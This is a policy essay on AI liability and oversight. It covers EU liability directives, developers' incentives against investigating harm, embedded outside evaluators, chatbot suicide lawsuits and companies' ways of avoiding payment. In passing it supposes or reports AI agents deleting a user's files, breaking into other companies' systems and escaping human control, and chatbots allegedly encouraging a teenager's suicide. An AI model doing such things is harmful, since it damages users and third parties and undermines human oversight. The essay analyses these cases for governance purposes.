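Suppose the invoice agent deletes a woman's family photographs from a folder she shares with a client of the accounting firm, and she shows that they vanished while the agent was working there. If the firm refuses to disclose its logs, the court presumes a defect. If it discloses logs that even experts struggle to interpret, she can rely on the rule about excessive difficulty without explaining how the model works. The firm could still win by producing a record showing that her nephew deleted the photographs.

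These rules help only after she has found the right company, and Article 9 covers only evidence the company has. The directive doesn't itself require the company to keep logs. The timber supplier can't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, for claims under national laws that require fault. Companies such as the timber supplier could have used it. If a company refused a victim's request for evidence about a high-risk system, a court could have ordered the company to preserve and disclose that evidence, even before a lawsuit. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

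Under the proposal, courts would also have presumed a causal link between the company's fault and the AI's output if the victim proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output led to the damage. For systems that aren't high-risk, such as the invoice agent, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

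The supplier would therefore have gained little. It would still have had to identify the accounting firm, obtain the logs, and prove that the firm was careless and that the agent deleted the records.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a big mistake and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

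The center-right is not entirely united. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Act is sufficient for autonomous agents.

Kokalari's answer works better for preventing harm than for compensating victims. The Commission can fine a developer under the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the people harmed by the developer's agents, and the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. There is still a case for waiting, because the Product Liability Directive applies only from 9 December 2026 and courts have not yet used its presumptions. But waiting won't show how well the directive protects businesses, since they can't sue under it. If the Parliament wants to help victims like the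 timber supplier, it should ask for additions to the 2022 text, including logging and disclosure duties for agents that aren't high-risk.

### The objection that liability discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives a developer a reason not to look for evidence. If a developer tests its model and finds that it breaks into other companies' systems, a victim's lawyer can use the result to show that the model was capable of causing the harm. The lawyer can also show that the developer knew, which may lead to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test might look careless, but it has no such result to hand over.

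Liability discourages AI companies from learning about the dangers of their products, as it does makers of toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for AI, because regulators can require chemical and car makers to test their products, while comparable rules for frontier AI are largely missing. Most of the people who understand the newest models also work for the companies that build them. Society therefore relies on those companies to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as models escaping human control. He thinks learning about these dangers may be the most urgent task in governing AI.

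Strict liability would not solve this. A victim would no longer need to prove that the developer was careless, but proof that the developer knew of the danger could still increase the award. Evidence of causation would become even more damaging to the developer, because the victim would need to prove little else.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals attack someone through the developer's own service, its logs may connect the attack to the model. If they run a published copy, the victim may never learn which model they used. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is more dangerous. Under negligence, a court might find that choice careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate that it would not have under strict liability.

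*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues, by contrast, that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this for nuclear operators. This is plausible for a company whose records show good decisions, but one whose managers ignored warnings is better off without a record of it. If documentation is voluntary, the companies that least need watching will probably produce most of it.

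### What it costs a developer to look

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's agents have already caused $30 million of harm through a hidden flaw and will cause another $40 million if nobody fixes it. A $1 million investigation would find the flaw if it exists, and the developer could then fix it for free. If the developer discloses the harm, it pays the victims in full. Otherwise, it pays only if the victims discover the cause themselves.

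| What the developer does | Expected cost if victims have a 10% chance of discovering the cause | Expected cost if they have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | $1.4 million | $7.0 million |
| Investigates and fixes the flaw secretly | $1.6 million | $4.0 million |
| Investigates, fixes the flaw and discloses the harm | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |

The investigation would cost $1 million and prevent $8 million of expected future harm. But if victims rarely discover the cause of their harm, the developer's cheapest choice is not to investigate. If they discover it half the time, its cheapest choice is to investigate but not disclose what it finds, which prevents the future harm but leaves most past victims without compensation.

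Lawmakers can respond in four ways. The first is to make testing compulsory, so that developers can't choose to remain ignorant of the dangers. This works for known dangers, such as hacking, for which a regulator can specify a test. It works less well for dangers that nobody has thought of, and a developer that fears lawsuits may run only the required tests.

They can also require outside evaluators, who make the truth more likely to be discovered. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% makes not investigating five times as expensive.

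A third response is to protect good-faith safety research. If disclosure led to punitive damages as large as the compensation, disclosing would cost the developer $13 million instead of $7 million. A law could bar victims from using a safety study to obtain punitive damages, but still let them use the logs and claim full compensation. American law has precedents for this. A victim can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, and courts can't admit federal investigators' conclusions about plane crashes in lawsuits for damages. The protection should end if the developer hides an incident or ignores what it found. Otherwise companies could label every embarrassing document as safety research.

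Finally, lawmakers can punish concealment by making developers that stayed silent or didn't investigate pay a multiple of the harm. For disclosure to be the cheapest choice, that multiple has to exceed two if victims discover the cause half the time, and ten if they discover it only 10% of the time. Outside evaluators make discovery more likely, so much smaller penalties are enough.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a lawsuit after failing to take reasonable steps to find and disclose the harm, or after failing to employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, executives and directors could be personally liable if the developer had no such evaluators, or if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster. He doubts that such changes could adequately offset developers' incentive not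 to look for harm, because any exposure to liability creates that incentive. He therefore wants regulation to require the investigation directly.

### Embedded evaluators

Two developers have since voluntarily let in outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

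Such access could have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach. Transluce found traces of related activity using only public records, so it would probably find more with internal logs. But a handful of people can't read billions of agent runs, so they would do more good by testing the company's search tools, such as by planting records of fake break-ins and checking whether the tools find them.

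The evaluators' independence is less secure than a bank examiner's, because an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later decline to renew the arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its regulators. Ramakrishnan warned before either announcement that evaluators who depend on a company for access have strong reasons not to upset it. He also noted that several of METR's staff had worked at frontier companies. Evaluators also won't see an agent's misbehavior if the agreed scope leaves out the training runs in which it occurs.

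Evaluators also create evidence, and an American court can usually order them to hand over their notes. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to limit what evaluators examine. Anthropic and OpenAI invited them anyway, which suggests that fear of liability doesn't always stop developers from doing so. But the companies invited them after a summer of embarrassing breaches, and might be less willing in a year with fewer.

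A statute could require the largest developers to give evaluators access, and let a regulator choose the evaluators. Fees from all the developers would pay for the work. The evaluators would have to report serious incidents to the regulator and the victims within a few days, and the developer could not delay those reports. This would be excessive for the accounting firm, where an inspector could do much of the same work in a few visits a year by planting errors and comparing the agent's logs with bank records.

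## Checking whether companies change their conduct

The last of the four claims is a prediction that responsible companies will deploy AI under supervision. Published frameworks, audit certificates and oversight officers are easy to count, but a company can have all of them without changing how it runs its agents. A legislature has to measure supervision and harm directly to know whether its law works.

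### Four measures

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky actions that a person can stop in time | Inspectors sample the logs of firms that run agents | Firms relabel risky actions as routine |
| Share of planted errors that firms stop | Inspectors plant the same errors at many firms | Reviewers learn to recognize the planted errors |
| Harm to third parties per million agent actions | Incident reports and a yearly survey of randomly chosen businesses | Better reporting looks like more harm, and quiet years reveal little about rare disasters |
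| Payment share | The regulator compares damages and settlements with the estimated harm | Secret settlements hide payments, and payments for unfounded claims inflate the share |

Reported incidents can rise even when actual incidents fall. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in the year before a law requires reporting, and 30 are reported. If agents cause 70 incidents after the law takes effect and 90% are reported, the regulator will receive 63 reports. Reports will have more than doubled, although incidents fell by 30%. The survey would correct for this by finding victims who never appeared in any report.

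Companies might also have improved without the law. To test this, a legislature could phase the law in and compare covered firms with similar firms not yet covered, as Boomhower did with the Texas oil bonds. Suppose 400 firms run invoice agents and half of them come under the law a year early. If the law cuts each firm's yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 4% to 1%, the covered firms will have about two such losses that year and the others about eight. But even if the law had no effect, the covered half would have two or fewer of the ten losses about 5% of the time. Planted errors and small incidents are more common, so most of the evidence would have to come from them.

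This method doesn't work for frontier developers because there are too few of them. The closest test so far is to compare the dates of lawsuits over chatbots with the dates of the companies' safety changes.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, started using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023 and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbots had abused her son sexually and emotionally. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she also alleged that the program "misrepresents itself as a real person".

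The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Futurism reports that they relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that a chatbot's output is protected speech even if it allegedly leads to a suicide. According to the Free Speech Center, their lawyers warned that a ruling against the defendants could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She was not prepared to treat the app's output as speech at that stage. She held that the app is a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters express. Under that distinction, a product claim could rest on the app's failure to check a child's age, but not on a character's bleak view of life. She also allowed claims against Google for its part in developing the technology, which gave Garcia a defendant that could certainly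 pay damages.

Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, because one federal trial judge issued it early in the case. The companies settled Garcia's suit and several similar ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. If this is true, OpenAI was monitoring his conversations without supervising them. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

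The case is still at an early stage. On 30 January 2026, a judge ordered it to proceed together with similar cases against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counted 12. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The plaintiffs may have to show that a safer design was feasible, which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists among the open questions. One possible design is a chatbot that ends a dangerous conversation and alerts a trained person.

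Four more people sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and eight state attorneys general filed suits the same day. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### What the companies changed

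| Date | Company | Change | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis-line messages, time reminders, stronger filters for minors | Garcia sued |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate model for teenagers | Families in Texas sued |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems to be in acute distress | Raine's parents sued |
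| November 2025 | Character.AI | No more open-ended chats for under-18s | More suits, a federal inquiry and a new California law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates users' ages | The California law took effect |

Each company announced safety measures within about a day of the first suit against it. The companies could hardly have designed these measures in a day, so some of the work must have begun earlier. The suits may have sped up that work, or only affected when the companies announced the measures.

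Character.AI's most drastic change, stopping open-ended chats for minors, is harder to explain. It came a year after Garcia sued and six months after Judge Conway's ruling, but also weeks after California passed a law on companion chatbots. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

Lawsuits, publicity and new laws also influence each other. Garcia's lawsuit had already made her son's case widely known when she testified about him before a Senate committee (Garcia, 2025). Publicity can also be enough to change a company's conduct without a lawsuit from a bereaved family. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after Reuters reported that its internal rules had allowed romantic ones. Liability probably made Character.AI and OpenAI act sooner, but the dates don't establish that expected damages were the main reason.

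Almost all of the changes were filters, warnings and age limits. The main exception is OpenAI's alert system. When the software flags a teenager's conversation, a small team of trained people reviews it before OpenAI contacts the parents. This is human supervision, but it helps only if a parent has linked their account to the teenager's and the software detects the danger. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many flagged conversations each reviewer handles and how long a family waits for an alert.

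Character.AI excluded teenagers, its riskiest customers, instead of supervising them. By May 2026, 404 Media reported, it had also added new content restrictions and intrusive age verification. These changes resemble the narrowing of the invoice agent, which reduced harm without any reviewers. But teenagers who lose access to one chatbot may move to another with weaker safeguards. A study of whether excluding them worked would have to follow the teenagers, because Character.AI's own figures would improve even if the teenagers came to harm elsewhere.

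### Whether the lawsuits ruined Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its finances suggest that the operational problems alone were enough to bankrupt it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's court declaration that the company spent $56.1 million on computing power in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, and that its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would therefore have lost money even with no legal costs or employees.

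The lawsuits may still have made matters worse by adding legal costs and leading the company to turn away teenagers who saw its ads. They may also have discouraged investors. But the bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability destroys good companies, or that it removes dangerous ones.

### What liability has cost innovation elsewhere

Medical implants provide better evidence. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek made jaw implants using a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon in each. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent years and millions of dollars defending itself. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

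*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of such materials did not change significantly, so the drop in patenting was among the companies they had supplied.

The equivalent for AI would be a developer that stops serving accounting firms because joint and several liability might make it pay for their mistakes. In 1998, Congress let suppliers of implant materials get out of such lawsuits early but left the implants' manufacturers liable. Lawmakers could similarly protect an AI developer that supplied a sound model and had no control over how the deployer used it.

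Patents are an imperfect measure because some of the missing inventions might have been dangerous. Liability can also encourage invention by making safer products more valuable. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell by about 14% after states limited damages for malpractice. Doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits apparently had less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. If the accounting firm faced no liability, companies that sell screening software for AI agents would likewise lose customers.

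The history of American vaccines is a stronger warning. Parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough because they believed it had caused brain damage. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its yearly sales of the vaccine. By 1986 it was charging $11.40 a dose and attributed $8 of that to liability. Later research found no evidence that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage.

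Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, now financed by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the fund before suing, and they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Such a fund needs a list of injuries and some knowledge of what causes them. Scientists have both for vaccines, but nobody yet has them for AI agents. The episode also shows a danger in presuming causation. If courts often hold companies responsible for harm they did not cause, the payment share can exceed 1, and companies may withdraw products that do more good than harm.

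### The case against broad liability

Critics of broad liability think courts will see the harm an AI system does and miss the benefits. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 suicidal people to seek help but fails to persuade another, whose family sues. The jury won't hear from the 100 people the chatbot helped. If the company then blocks every conversation about suicide, nobody will sue on behalf of the people it stops helping.

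The critics also object that a jury judges a company's precautions years later, already knowing the outcome, and that juries in fifty states may disagree. Large developers can withstand this uncertainty, but a startup may not survive a single lawsuit, even one it would have won. Broad liability could therefore leave the market to the large developers, which most need supervision.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has proposed an alternative in which government-licensed private organizations would set standards and certify developers that opt in. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally prefers laws that target harmful uses of a technology to burdens on the technology itself.

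Supporters can reply that negligence law already lets a court consider the people a chatbot helps. OpenAI could present evidence of how often its conversations lead to treatment, which it is better placed to collect than anyone else. Immunity also leaves the cost of an accident with the victim rather than removing it. Ball's certifiers, like the auditors in Illinois, might be lenient to keep developers' business, and government licensing would have to prevent that.

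The critics are most convincing about companies that had no control over the harm, as with DuPont, and about injuries whose cause is uncertain, as with the vaccine. They are less convincing about a company that received clear warnings and could have acted on them cheaply. The Raines allege that OpenAI was such a company, and a court has yet to decide whether they are right.

### How companies avoid paying

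| Method | Sign that reveals it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | The terms forbid uses that the company knows are common | Courts judge the design by how customers really behave |
| Thinly funded subsidiaries | One company runs the agent while another keeps the revenue | Compulsory insurance, with the parent company liable for any shortfall |
| Moving abroad | Assets and logs leave the country but customers stay | Foreign companies must have local insurance before they may serve local customers |
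| Lobbying for shields | A bill grants immunity without setting a minimum level of safety | Legislators tie protection to test results and give it an end date |
| Nominal supervisors | Reviewers approve planted errors within seconds | Workload limits, and liability for the company instead of the reviewer |

OpenAI's defense in *Raine* relies partly on its terms of use. If millions of teenagers use ChatGPT in ways the terms forbid, a court should treat that use as foreseeable and as something OpenAI has to design for. The Florida jury reasoned similarly about distracted Tesla drivers.

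A company can save money by moving its AI agent to a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose the accounting firm transfers its invoice agent to a subsidiary with $2 million. Without human approval, the subsidiary would expect to pay $80,000 a year in damages (4% of $2 million). Under full liability, the firm would have spent $1.5 million a year on approval and damages, so the transfer saves it $1.42 million a year. Approval would be worthwhile again only if the subsidiary needed to carry more than $33 million of cover, at a price that depended on whether it supervised the agent.

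Bankruptcy can likewise separate a product from its past liabilities. Character.AI is asking a court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with unpaid claims would then usually have to seek a share of the sale price and could not pursue the buyer. Buyers pay more for assets without old debts, which leaves more money for creditors, including victims. But the next owner of a harmful product may start with no liability for the harm it has already caused.

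Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with an offer of over $32 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and that Character.AI named the investment firm behind it only because the judge insisted. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy. Character.AI now promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it won't transfer any accounts of under-18s to the buyer. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. It could approve the sale on the condition that the buyer keeps the age limits, and a legislature could require buyers in such cases to carry insurance.

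American courts can often hear a case about harm to people in the United States even if the company has moved abroad, but collecting the money is difficult. A developer that earns $300 million a year from American customers would pay a $5 million insurance premium to keep them. One that earns $2 million would probably leave or ignore the rule, and regulators would have to ask cloud hosts and payment companies to stop serving it.

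Companies can seek protection from liability in court as well as through bills like Illinois SB 3444. If an appeals court accepted Character.AI's free-speech argument, chatbot companies could gain broad protection without new legislation. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by regulating features such as age checks, alerts and stop controls, which are easier to separate from the ideas a chatbot expresses.

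Approval rates don't reveal nominal supervisors, because a good reviewer also approves nearly everything. Inspectors need planted errors to tell the two apart.

### Voluntary restraint

Some companies delay releases or training without an order from a court or regulator. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

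Expected damages alone can't easily explain this, because Anthropic will lose sales and victims of misuse would have trouble winning a lawsuit against it under current law. Its leaders may fear what their models could do. They may also want to keep the trust of customers and employees, or to influence the new Congress. Liability could still have played a part, since the nonprofits' lawsuit against Anthropic and four other developers had been filed less than three weeks earlier.

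Whatever its motive, the company can end the pause at any time, and its competitors don't have to join. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Companies may also abandon their promises once attention moves elsewhere. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state lawsuits against OpenAI cite its unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research.

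Those suits, like the Illinois fines for breaking a framework, could make companies keep their promises but also make fewer of them. To counter the second effect, a regulator could require any company that announces a pause to publish the test its filters must pass before it resumes releases, and to let an outside evaluator run that test.
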